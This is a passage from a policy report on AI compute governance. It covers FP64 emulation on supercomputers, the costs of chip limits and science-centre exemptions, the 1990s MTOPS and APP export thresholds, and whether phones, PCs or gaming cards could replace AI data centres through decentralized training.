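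The gain is smaller on Horizon, a new machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). According to TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026), its GPUs reach 160 petaflops (160,000 trillion operations per second) with their 64-bit units and about 288 with the Ozaki scheme, or 1.8 times as many. This gain also applies only to matrix multiplication.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), from TACC and a computing centre in Pittsburgh, used emulation in another materials program without changing its code. They found that accuracy depended on the problem's properties as well as the number of bits, so the precision needs tuning.

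Dataconomy reports that Nicholas Malaya of AMD doubts emulation will do as well in real physical simulations as in benchmarks. Dan Ernst of Nvidia replies that the result "is still FP64", meaning full 64-bit precision reached by a different method. Each man works for a company that sells the approach he defends. Liu and colleagues' finding supports a middle position, that emulation works but needs checking for each kind of problem.

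Another objection, which Lockwood raises in *Ozaki scheme*, is that emulation needs extra memory and many simulations are already short of it. Seven 8-bit slices add seven bytes to the original number's eight, so storing all the slices of a matrix at once nearly doubles the space it needs.

The scheme's most serious limitation is that it only multiplies matrices. Many simulations spend their time updating each cell from its neighbours, or working with matrices that consist almost entirely of zeros. A second TOP500 test, HPCG, imitates this kind of work. El Capitan, the fastest American machine, scores 1 percent as high on HPCG as on the main test. Its speed on such work is limited mostly by memory, so faster 64-bit arithmetic, emulated or native, would help little. Rubin's modest native speed may matter less for these programs than it appears to in the table. The B300 is too slow even for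 them, since it can do only about one 64-bit operation for each number it reads from memory.

Scientists can also redesign a calculation to start with a low-precision answer and then correct it. To solve 3x = 1 with two-digit arithmetic, a program might first get 0.33. It then checks the answer precisely, finds that 3 × 0.33 falls short of 1 by 0.01, and solves for the correction, 0.0033. The sum, 0.3333, has four correct digits. On a TOP500 test that allows this method, El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops, almost ten times its speed with 64-bit numbers throughout. JUPITER, the German machine, goes from 1.0 to 7.9 exaflops. Low-precision circuits made for AI are therefore already useful for simulation, at least for problems that suit them.

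### Who uses Alps

Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and entered full production in January 2025. Software divides it into separate platforms, including one for general science, one for climate and weather, and one for the Swiss AI Initiative, which builds open language models (CSCS slides, 2026). The centre can move chips between platforms without changing the hardware.

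The general research programme, called the User Lab, used 7.58 million node-hours in 2025. A node is one server, and an Alps GPU node holds four chips. CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* divides the hours by field:

| Field | Share of User Lab time |
|---|---|
| Physics | 35% |
| Chemistry and materials | 29% |
| Earth and environmental science | 19% |
| Life science | 7% |
| Mechanics and engineering | 7% |
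| Computer science | 2% |

These hours are at most a third of what the GPU nodes could supply in a year. The rest includes the AI Initiative's share, which the breakdown omits. *Swiss AI Initiative* (2026), a blog post, gives that share as more than 10 million GPU-hours, or 2.5 million node-hours. If that figure is right, AI had about a third as much time as the User Lab. It may have had less, because the initiative began in December 2023 and the hours may cover several years.

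The 2 percent for computer science doesn't measure the AI share of the User Lab either. When a physicist trains a neural network to imitate a slow simulation, that work counts as physics. Finding out how much AI work Alps does would require looking at individual projects.

### What a chip limit would cost

A rule that took away GPUs but spared CPUs would remove 72 percent of Horizon's native 64-bit speed. Its 4,000 GPUs provide 160 petaflops, and its 4,752 CPU servers provide about 62 (4,752 × 13 teraflops). Programs that benefit from emulation would lose more. Even so, the remaining CPUs would be about 1.6 times as fast as all of Frontera, the 39-petaflop machine that Horizon replaces.

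A limit on cluster size would be harsher. Each Horizon GPU has a TPP of about 40,000, so together they equal about 10,000 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster and sets its general limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

The effect on research would depend on the program. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* reports that ICON, a climate model, simulated about 146 days in 24 hours on 20,480 of JUPITER's chips, using cells 1 kilometre across. At that rate, a 30-year simulation would take about 75 days on most of the machine. With half the chips, it would take at least five months unless the scientists accepted larger cells and less detail about storms.

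LineShine shows that a CPU-only machine can lead the world, and it delivers only about 15 percent less 64-bit speed per watt than El Capitan. But centres in other countries could not switch to such CPUs quickly, because LineShine's processor is a custom design and a similar one would take years to develop. Regulators also could not treat such a machine as harmless, because LineShine and JUPITER have practically the same score, 7.92 exaflops, in the TOP500 test that allows low precision.

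A chip maker could instead sell centres an accelerator that has fast 64-bit circuits but whose low-precision circuits are permanently disabled. An MI430X altered this way would still do 200 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a fifth of the H100's 16-bit speed, so it would be a poor but usable AI chip. The rule would have to count only low-precision operations, since the ordinary TPP formula gives the altered chip a score of 12,800. The chip would also be useless for emulation, so centres could do less with it as scientists come to rely more on the Ozaki scheme.

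### Exempting approved centres

Governments could let named centres keep their AI chips on condition that they use them for science. Much of the necessary paperwork already exists. Researchers and companies that want time on JUPITER must go through a scientific review and publish their results, according to the Helmholtz Association's *New exascale computer*. Alps also uses peer review for its User Lab. The TOP500 list would be a bad criterion for choosing these centres, because it includes Microsoft's Eagle, a commercial cloud system with H100s.

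Checking every program would be impractical. Users of TACC's four largest systems submit 477 jobs an hour, each on up to 2,048 servers for up to 48 hours, according to *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Stanzione, 2026). That is more than 4 million jobs a year.

But a regulator worried about large training runs could ignore nearly all of them. If a Horizon GPU achieves 1,000 trillion useful operations per second in training, 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, then a run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 28,000 GPU-hours. That would be a small run, a sixtieth the size of Llama 3 70B's. Horizon has 35 million GPU-hours a year, so at most about 1,250 projects could each use 28,000, and the real number would probably be far lower. The centre already charges each project for its hours, so inspectors could start with those accounts and then read the largest users' programs and data.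 They would also have to check for developers who pass a half-trained model from one project to the next.

Emulation means that inspectors can less reliably recognise simulations automatically by their heavy use of the 64-bit circuits. A simulation that uses the Ozaki scheme runs on the same matrix units as a training run, so inspectors would need to see the program itself, or enough of its behaviour to distinguish the two.

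The exemption would also have to define how much AI work counts as science. Stanzione, who directs TACC, expects its future work to include AI and models that imitate simulations, and thinks AI agents will lead to more conventional simulation as well. A rule could permit small scientific networks and forbid large language models. But at Jülich, training large language models is part of JUPITER's official purpose. Astrid Lambrecht, who chairs the research centre's board, says the machine will let Europe train the largest AI models independently. To pass an inspection under that rule, her centre would probably have to give up some of the work it bought the machine to do.

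An exemption checked this way seems practical for open research within one country, because the government usually funds the centre and can withdraw the money. An international agreement would be harder to apply to machines like El Capitan, which belongs to the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The US is unlikely to let foreign inspectors read its programs, so other countries would have to trust the American account of what the machine does, or insist on limiting its chips along with everyone else's.

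## Computer export limits of the 1990s that ordinary PCs overtook

From 1991 to 2006, the US government used a single speed score to decide which computers needed an export licence. It wanted to keep supercomputers away from weapons programmes in countries such as China and Russia while letting American companies sell other computers freely. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit, and the government raised it seven times in ten years.

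### What MTOPS measured

The score was in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, it measured theoretical peak performance and adjusted for the length of the numbers. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted as one, and an operation on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds. The 733-megahertz Pentium III, a fast PC chip in October 1999, scored 1,710 MTOPS, or 2.3 operations per clock cycle.

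The limit applied to whole computers, and a computer with several processors scored almost as much as the processors' individual scores added together. A computer with eight 550-megahertz Pentium IIIs scored 8,983, seven times as much as a computer with one. These scores are manufacturers' estimates, reported in *Export Controls* (1999) by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress.

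From 1996 the limit also depended on the destination country's tier. Western Europe and Japan were in Tier 1 and could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and until August 2000 its limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

### Seven increases in ten years

The table shows the main limits, which from 1996 are those for Tier 3. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report.

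| Date | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | A fast PC chip of the time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | At most 66 (486, 66 MHz) |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | At most 200 (Pentium, 100 MHz) |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | At most 332 (Pentium, 166 MHz) |
| August 1999 | 2,000 | 12,300 | 1,710 (Pentium III, 733 MHz) |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 | 20,000 | About 1,870 (Pentium III, 800 MHz) |
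| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | About 4,000 (Pentium 4, 1.5 GHz) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | About 5,900 (Pentium 4, 2.2 GHz) |

The PC figures up to 1996 are upper bounds, calculated from each chip's clock speed and the one or two instructions it could complete per cycle. The figures for early 2000, 2001 and 2002 are scaled up from the scores of slower versions of the same chips.

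Only the limit for military buyers ever came within reach of a single PC chip. The civilian limit rose mainly because of business servers with several processors. Officials chose 28,000 because they expected eight-processor servers scoring 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001. The limit of 190,000 matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips. Industry also pressed for increases. In February 2000, *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, a statement from the lobby group CCRE, warned that a standard server with four Itaniums would score 23,731, above the civilian limit at the time.

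The government left one limit unchanged, requiring a licence to export computers of 6 MTOPS or more to countries it accused of supporting terrorism. That was roughly the score of Intel's 386, a PC chip from 1985. By 2004 new desktops scored 6,000 to 12,000, so the limit covered practically every computer on sale. This hardly mattered for countries already under a near-embargo, but it shows how a fixed limit can come to cover ordinary computers as they get faster.

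### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 desktop computer in the summer of 1999. Even the 400-megahertz version scored 2,469, above the 2,000 limit. Apple advertised this on television, claiming that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time and calling Pentium PCs "harmless". Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* repeats the claim that the government banned sales to 50 countries.

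The actual rule was milder. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), a seller needed a licence to sell to military buyers in Tier 3 countries. For civilian buyers, it had to notify the government first and needed a licence only if an agency objected. These steps were still a nuisance for anyone selling Macs one at a time. The technology writer Dyson (1999) shared a letter from an Apple dealer in Russia who was waiting for Apple to get a licence.

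The government had already decided in July to raise the limit to 6,500. But the law required about six months' notice to Congress, so the change took effect only on 23 January 2000. The Mac came out between those dates, while the old limit still applied.

The G4 scored 6.2 per clock cycle, compared with the Pentium III's 2.3, largely because of a vector unit that Apple promoted for work with pictures and video. This unit handled numbers of 32 bits or fewer, which are of limited use for the weapons simulations that worried the government. It still pushed a home computer over a limit meant for supercomputers, much as matrix units later pushed the RTX 4090 over an export limit. Some PCs with other chips were not "harmless" by this measure either. AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon scored 2,130, and a PC with two 733-megahertz Pentium IIIs scored 3,177.

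### The PlayStation 2

Japan had a similar problem with Sony's PlayStation 2, a game console that went on sale there in March 2000. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reports that the trade ministry first restricted exports because of the console's encryption, then added more restrictions in April because its parts might be useful in weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reports that the concern was fast image processing, which missile guidance also needs.

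The reports don't mention a speed limit. Exporters needed a permit for more than $472 worth of such goods, and the console cost $376, so a traveller could take one out of Japan without a permit, but not two. Sony had already sold 1.4 million. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* reports that the ministry simplified the procedure within days and that the minister called the console "a general-purpose product". Japan's test, which was based on what a circuit could do, had covered a game console, just as the American speed test had covered a Mac.

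### Why auditors judged the limits ineffective

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the American system was ineffective because its limits applied only to single machines. Buyers could link computers that needed no licence, and people had already built such clusters with scores of up to about 70,000, two and a half times the limit. The scores of about 20 of the fastest mass-market chips of August 2000 add up to that figure, though simple addition overstates a cluster's real speed.

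Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Much of the software was free, and shops around the world sold the network equipment. A research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, had a cluster. But clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines and took more labour to run. Some problems could not be split among many computers. For those, a limit on specialised supercomputers could still work, and the world bought only about 300 of these a year.

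GAO also objected that officials justified each increase by looking at which computers were on sale and said little about what a foreign military could do with them. The president's report of August 2000 mentioned 22 military applications, although a government study had listed 172 that ran on computers within the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made much the same criticism of the increase to 190,000.

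The officials reasonably answered that a limit on something anybody can buy protects nothing. Many military tasks also needed surprisingly little speed. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the often-cited example of the F-22 fighter, whose designers used a Cray supercomputer with a score of 958, which a good PC exceeded by late 1999.

The limits were fairly light for legitimate buyers. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries, and only 141 needed a licence. Checking where the computers ended up was harder. In January 2002, inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits, though some were for computers no longer fast enough to count as high-performance.

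### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap PC chips now had multimedia circuits for short numbers, which could double their MTOPS score without making them better at science. The new formula counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

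**APP = trillions of 64-bit operations per second × weight**

The weight is 0.9 for the vector processors in traditional supercomputers and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives worked examples. One core of an AMD Opteron server chip, at 2.6 gigahertz and two operations per cycle, performs 0.0052 trillion operations per second, so its APP is 0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.00156. A server with four such cores has an APP of 0.00624. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 of these cores, joined by Cray's own network, has an APP of 6.39 and needs a licence for export to Tier 3 countries.

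If a buyer links the same 4,096 cores with ordinary Ethernet, however, the APP of the whole cluster is still 0.00624, because the formula counts only the fastest server in a cluster that uses standard network equipment. This thoroughly spared ordinary computers from the limits, but it ignored the performance gained by clustering them.

The APP formula would be almost useless for limiting AI. A chip without 64-bit arithmetic scores zero. Nvidia's B300, with about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, would score about 0.3, below the 2006 limit. An AI data centre that connects its servers with InfiniBand or Ethernet, both of which the guide treats as standard, would score no higher than a single server. Current AI chip rules use TPP, which again counts operations on the shorter numbers that APP was designed to leave out.

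### How fast a fixed threshold ages

The 2006 limit also became outdated. The government was already preparing to raise it in early 2011, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. AMD (2026) still calculates APP for its server processors. By the APP formula, its 192-core EPYC 9965 scores about 4 at its base clock speed, more than five times the 2006 limit for a whole supercomputer.

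Desktop chips took longer. A two-core chip of 2006 at 2.6 gigahertz scored 0.003. AMD's 16-core Ryzen 9 9950X of 2024 performs 32 operations per core per cycle at 4.3 gigahertz, for a score of 0.66. Scores rose 210-fold in 18 years, doubling every 2.3 years. PC chips had improved faster before that, doubling every 1.7 years from the 386's 6 MTOPS in 1985 to 1,710 MTOPS in 1999.

If consumer devices double in speed at a steady rate, the life of a threshold is:

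**years until overtaken = doubling time × log₂ (threshold ÷ speed of the fastest consumer device)**

| Threshold compared with the fastest consumer device | Speed doubles every 2 years | Speed doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 3 years |
| 4 times | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 times | 7 years | 10 years |
| 100 times | 13 years | 20 years |

A regulator who sets the threshold at four times the fastest device's performance, and wants it never to fall below twice the fastest device's performance, has to double it every two or three years, an average increase of 41 or 26 percent a year. Notice periods use up some of the margin, since devices become 12 to 19 percent faster in six months. From 1999 the US government promised to review its limits every six months (Federal Register, 2000), but the Mac still overtook them.

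A threshold set at the H100's TPP would be 2.4 times the RTX 5090's. Gaming cards would overtake that threshold between mid-2027 and late 2028, counting from the RTX 5090's launch in January 2025. The threshold may last longer, because the RTX 5090's TPP is only 27 percent higher than that of its predecessor, released 27 months earlier.

### What carries over to AI

A fixed performance threshold for AI chips would clearly become outdated, as the limits of the 1990s did. But a consumer device that passes a threshold is dangerous only if it can do the job the threshold was meant to prevent. In the 1990s, a single PC often could. An RTX 5090, by contrast, would need nearly 500 years at its nominal speed to train Llama 3 70B. To finish in one year, a card would have to be about 500 times as fast. That is nine doublings, which would take 18 to 27 years if speed doubles every two to three years.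 Better training methods would shorten that time.

The small number of companies that make the best AI chips is a less convincing difference from the 1990s. In 1999 GAO noted that American companies and their partners already dominated the market for fast computers, yet the limits failed because the same chips went into millions of machines sold in shops. *Administration seeks changes* (Lucentini, 1999) reports that the official in charge of export controls said this had made such sales impossible to control. Data-centre AI chips mostly go to large buyers in large orders, so a regulator has a better chance of tracking them, but gaming cards are sold much as PCs were.

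One proposal from that time would have made the updates automatic. Sandia National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, suggested checking every six months which processors had entered mass production and setting the limit at a multiple of their speed. An official objected that such a limit would have nothing to do with national security.

That objection is stronger for AI. A training run of a given size doesn't become safer because PCs have improved, and as methods get better, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. A speed limit therefore has to rise over time to spare consumers, but may have to fall to prevent dangerous training. Once the limits needed for these two purposes meet, no single limit can serve both.

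## Whether phones and PCs can stand in for AI data centres

A speed limit that exempts every phone and PC works only if large numbers of them working together can't do an AI data centre's job. If they could, AI and general-purpose computing would have merged in the strongest sense, because consumer hardware could replace the hardware a government was trying to limit.

### The combined speed of a year's phones and PCs

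People buy about one and a half billion phones and PCs a year, so even slow NPUs add up. The table estimates the combined speed of the devices that makers shipped in 2025:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with a fast NPU | 140 million | 400 million | 740 million |
| TOPS per phone | 16 | 30 | 40 |
| PCs with an NPU | 78 million | 78 million | 84 million |
| TOPS per PC | 10 | 40 | 50 |
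| Total in H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | 7.6 million | 17 million |

The phone counts range from 11 to 58 percent of that year's 1.27 billion phones, which are the likely lower and upper limits on the share that can run a language model. NPUs in cheaper phones would add little. The PC counts come from Gartner's figures. The lowest phone speed is what Cai and colleagues measured on a 2024 flagship, and 40 TOPS is Microsoft's minimum for a Copilot+ PC. The last row divides the total by the H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a figure from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

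By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and perhaps 16 million of these were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total sold had tripled during the year, so about 13 million were new. In the middle case, the year's phones and PCs had a combined rated speed more than half that of the year's AI chips and more than four times that of all the chips OpenAI was using.

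The gap between AI data centres and consumer devices widened in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, about 30 million more than a year earlier. If makers ship 14 percent fewer phones but 143 million AI PCs, as IDC and Gartner forecast, the middle estimate for consumer devices would rise to only about 8 million H100-equivalents.

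Both sides of this comparison leave out gaming cards, which Epoch AI does not count among Nvidia's AI chips. Including them would change the comparison considerably, since one RTX 5090 has the same rated speed as 28 phones at 30 TOPS each.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls H100-equivalents an imperfect proxy even for comparing AI chips. The measure is much worse for phones, because training depends on memory and chip-to-chip links that phones don't have.

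### Memory for a 100-billion-parameter model

A training program has to store much more than the weights. For each weight, it calculates a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the error. The program's optimiser then uses the gradients to calculate how far to move each weight. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Most programs also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights so that small adjustments aren't lost to rounding.

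| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16 bits | 2 | 200 GB |
| Gradient, 16 bits | 2 | 200 GB |
| Master copy of the weight, 32 bits | 4 | 400 GB |
| Two running averages, 32 bits each | 8 | 800 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,600 GB |

Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 1,600 gigabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. Six GB300s or 20 H100s have enough. It would take 134 phones with 12 gigabytes each, even if the operating system and apps used no memory. One such phone could train a model of at most 750 million parameters, a quarter of the size of the model Apple puts on its phones. The real requirement is higher because the program also has to save intermediate results. Storing the optimizer's running averages in shorter formats would reduce it, but not nearly enough to train the 100-billion-parameter model on a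 single phone.

A developer can split the model so that each device holds only a few layers. But if a 100-billion-parameter model has 100 equal layers, training one layer takes 16 gigabytes of memory, which is still more than the phone has. Several phones would have to share each layer and exchange partial results throughout the calculation. Data-centre operators normally split a layer among chips in the same server, because these exchanges need the fastest links.

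### Sending gradients over a home connection

Alternatively, each participant can hold a full copy of the model and train it on different text. The participants average their gradients after every step so the copies stay identical. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of 16-bit gradients is 200 gigabytes.

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Sending one set of gradients at that speed takes 7.4 hours. Links between data-centre servers carry tens of gigabytes per second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research. At 50 gigabytes per second, the same transfer takes four seconds.

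A training run repeats this exchange many thousands of times. With 60,000 steps, the number in Pluralis's run, the home uploads alone would take about 50 years. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32-bit gradients, and gets 5,000 years. Nobody trains over the internet this way, and the runs that have succeeded all depend on sending far less data.

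### Heat, batteries and number formats

In Cai and colleagues' test, the NPU of a OnePlus 15 used about 9 watts while reading a prompt (815 tokens per second × 0.011 joules per token). Training would put a similar load on the chip, because it also processes many tokens at once. At 9 watts, a typical phone battery of about 70,000 joules lasts roughly two hours. Phones also have no fan, and their software slows the chip when it gets hot, so a phone under a pillow would run slower than the cooled phones in the test.

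Phones could therefore contribute only while charging. If each one worked eight hours a night at 5 trillion operations per second, about what the OnePlus achieved when processing the prompt, 120,000 phones could do the arithmetic for training Llama 3 70B in a year. That is a small fraction of the world's phones, so something other than arithmetic rules them out.

NPU ratings also assume 8-bit whole numbers, whereas training programs usually multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Cai and colleagues measured half the speed at 16 bits as at 8 bits. Phone NPUs work best when the developer fixes the range of values in advance, which is hard for gradients because they vary widely in size and change during training. The CPU would probably have to make the 32-bit adjustments to the master copy.

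Software is another obstacle. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek each have their own tools for converting neural networks into instructions for their NPUs, and they built these tools mainly to run models that have already been trained. Bryngelson did train a small network on Apple's Neural Engine, so better software could remove part of this obstacle. Nvidia's cards already have a common software system for training, which helps explain why volunteers train models on gaming cards and not on phones.

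### A model trained mostly on gaming and workstation cards

From May to June 2026, Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B over the internet, with a changing group of outside contributors. It divided the model into seven stages of four to six layers, and each machine held one stage. A machine ran its stage on a block of text and passed the result to a machine with the next stage.

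The result for one block contains 5,120 numbers for each of 4,096 tokens. At 16 bits per number, that is about 335 megabits, which takes 5.6 seconds to upload at 60 megabits per second. The calculation took only about 0.3 seconds. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that software could compress these results 100-fold, which cuts the upload to 0.06 seconds. Machines running the same stage adjusted their weights separately. Every 20 steps, they averaged 5 percent of the weights without pausing training.

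This worked well. Per unit of rated speed, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model, according to Avraham and colleagues. It kept running even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. But the machines' combined rated 16-bit speed equalled that of only about 40 H100s, so at 63 percent efficiency they did the work of about 25 H100s in one place.

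Few homes have a computer that could have joined the Pluralis network. Pluralis required a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. A Copilot+ PC can have as little as 16 gigabytes of main memory. Of the 330 contributed machines, 55 percent had RTX 4090 or 5090 graphics cards, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which supplied about 30 percent of the network's rated speed.

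The company had more volunteers than it could use. It admitted about 60 machines at a time and turned away every request from two-thirds of the internet addresses. More copies of a stage would have increased the total speed but would have been more likely to diverge. In smaller tests, training worked with machines that differed tenfold in speed, but it suffered when fewer than about 85 percent of the copies took part in the averaging. Phones and gaming cards differ in speed by more than tenfold, and participation might well fall below 85 percent if people unplugged their phones every morning.

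### A larger model on data-centre chips

The largest of these runs used data-centre chips rather than consumer hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that separate participants trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. About 17 contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s. Nvidia's chief executive put the price of one B200 at $30,000 to $40,000, so each participant needed chips worth about $240,000 or more. Memory is probably a large part of the reason they used these chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the model takes about 1,150 gigabytes, and eight B200s have around 1,500.

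Each participant trained its copy for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then calculated the total change in each weight. Software divided these changes into groups of 4,096 and sent the other participants only the 64 largest in each group, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each group therefore took 896 bits, while sending all its values at 32 bits each would have taken 131,072, about 146 times as many. Each participant saved what it hadn't sent and added most of it to its next set of changes.

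Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing almost 95 percent of the time. They assume upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second, but sending the roughly 2 gigabytes of compressed changes at that speed would take more than two minutes, so the real connections were probably faster. The method is still clearly an advance, since INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, needed more than eight minutes of exchange for every 38 minutes of computing.

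The FLOP figures for Covenant-72B and Consilience in this table come from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token:

| Model trained over the internet | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Compared with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1% |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 5% |
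| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.5% |

Llama 3 70B dates from 2024, and the largest centralised training runs are now far bigger. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not change this ratio much. Pluralis-8B, the only run in the table that mainly used gaming and workstation cards, used 15 times less computation than Covenant-72B, and so more than 10,000 times less than the largest runs. These ratios are rough because developers seldom publish how much computation they used to train their best models.

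Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres on almost twice as many tokens. This suggests that training over the internet did little harm to quality. But Llama 2 dates from 2023. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9 percent, while Google reports 60.0 for Gemma 4 E2B, which has 2.3 billion effective parameters and runs on a phone. The test settings differ, and E2B writes out its reasoning before answering, but a phone owner today would probably still get better answers from E2B, which Google trained in a data centre.

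### How large internet training could become

The computation used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for the largest centralised runs. Epoch AI calculates that the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued, but it doesn't expect this to happen in the 2020s. It thinks better compression could allow much larger runs, but doubts that the organisers can gather enough chips.

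One of its comparisons is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the project performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which over 100 days would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. This is an optimistic guide to training AI on home computers, because a protein simulation can run on one machine for hours without communicating with the others.

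Adding participants also makes each operation less useful. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one separately trained copy to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result, and a million would need 15 times as much. Nobody has tested anything near a million copies, so the last figure is little more than a guess.

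A slow connection holds up a large model less than a small one. When a developer makes each layer wider, the data passed between stages grows in proportion to the width, but the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. The effect helps gaming cards more than phones, because wider layers also need more memory.

Gaming cards can replace data-centre chips for training a fairly small model, though they are moderately less efficient. Phones and ordinary laptops can't do this, and faster NPUs alone wouldn't make it possible.

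### Running models on consumer devices

Running a trained model requires no gradients or optimiser, and a device that can hold the whole model can run it without contacting other devices. A phone that summarises an email this way fully replaces a data centre for that request. A hundred million phones can do this at once without any network between them, so it makes some sense to add up their computing power for this kind of work.

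The substitution fails when the model is too big for the device. Suppose ten phones share a 100-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, with 5 gigabytes of weights on each. To produce one token, each phone in turn works through its layers and sends the result to the next. Each phone needs about 65 milliseconds to read its weights at 77 gigabytes per second. If passing on the result takes 28 milliseconds, the median delay among Pluralis's contributors, the chain takes 0.93 seconds per token. It could process other users' requests at the same time, but each user would still get only about one token per second. A single PC with 128 gigabytes of memory would be several times as fast.

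Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, since the model's attempts at a task are inference. The machines making the attempts can use weights that are a few steps old, so they don't need to wait for each update. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way, with attempts from more than 800 machines over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the machines making attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the weights. Scattered machines can therefore do most of the computing for this kind of training, provided each has enough memory for the model.

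Data centres are also improving at inference faster than their rated speed suggests. Epoch AI found that their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when their 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Comparing phones with data centres by TOPS therefore increasingly overstates how much of their work phones could take over.

### Thompson and Spanuth's case that computing is splitting

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued that computing was fragmenting. CPUs improved for decades, they write, because every buyer helped pay for the next generation, which attracted more buyers. As progress slows, people replace their computers less often and makers have less money for improvements. Users whose work suits a specialised chip then switch to one, leaving fewer buyers to pay for better CPUs.

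The argument depends on how long a specialised chip keeps its lead. If CPUs get 48 percent better each year, as they did at their fastest, they catch up with a chip that is twice as fast in less than two years. At 8 percent a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, they take about nine years. A longer lead makes it easier to recover the cost of designing the chip. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that a chip twice as fast as a CPU had to sell about a million units to pay off when CPUs improved by 48 percent a year, but 81,000 when they improved by 8 percent. For a chip 100 times as fast, the number falls from 83,000 to 15,000.

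They expect specialised chips to work best for calculations that are parallel and regular, need few memory accesses and tolerate low precision. Training a neural network has all of these properties. Databases don't suit specialised chips, and some scientists need too few chips to justify a special design. People who run databases and these scientists would stay in a "slow lane" of CPUs that hardly improve.

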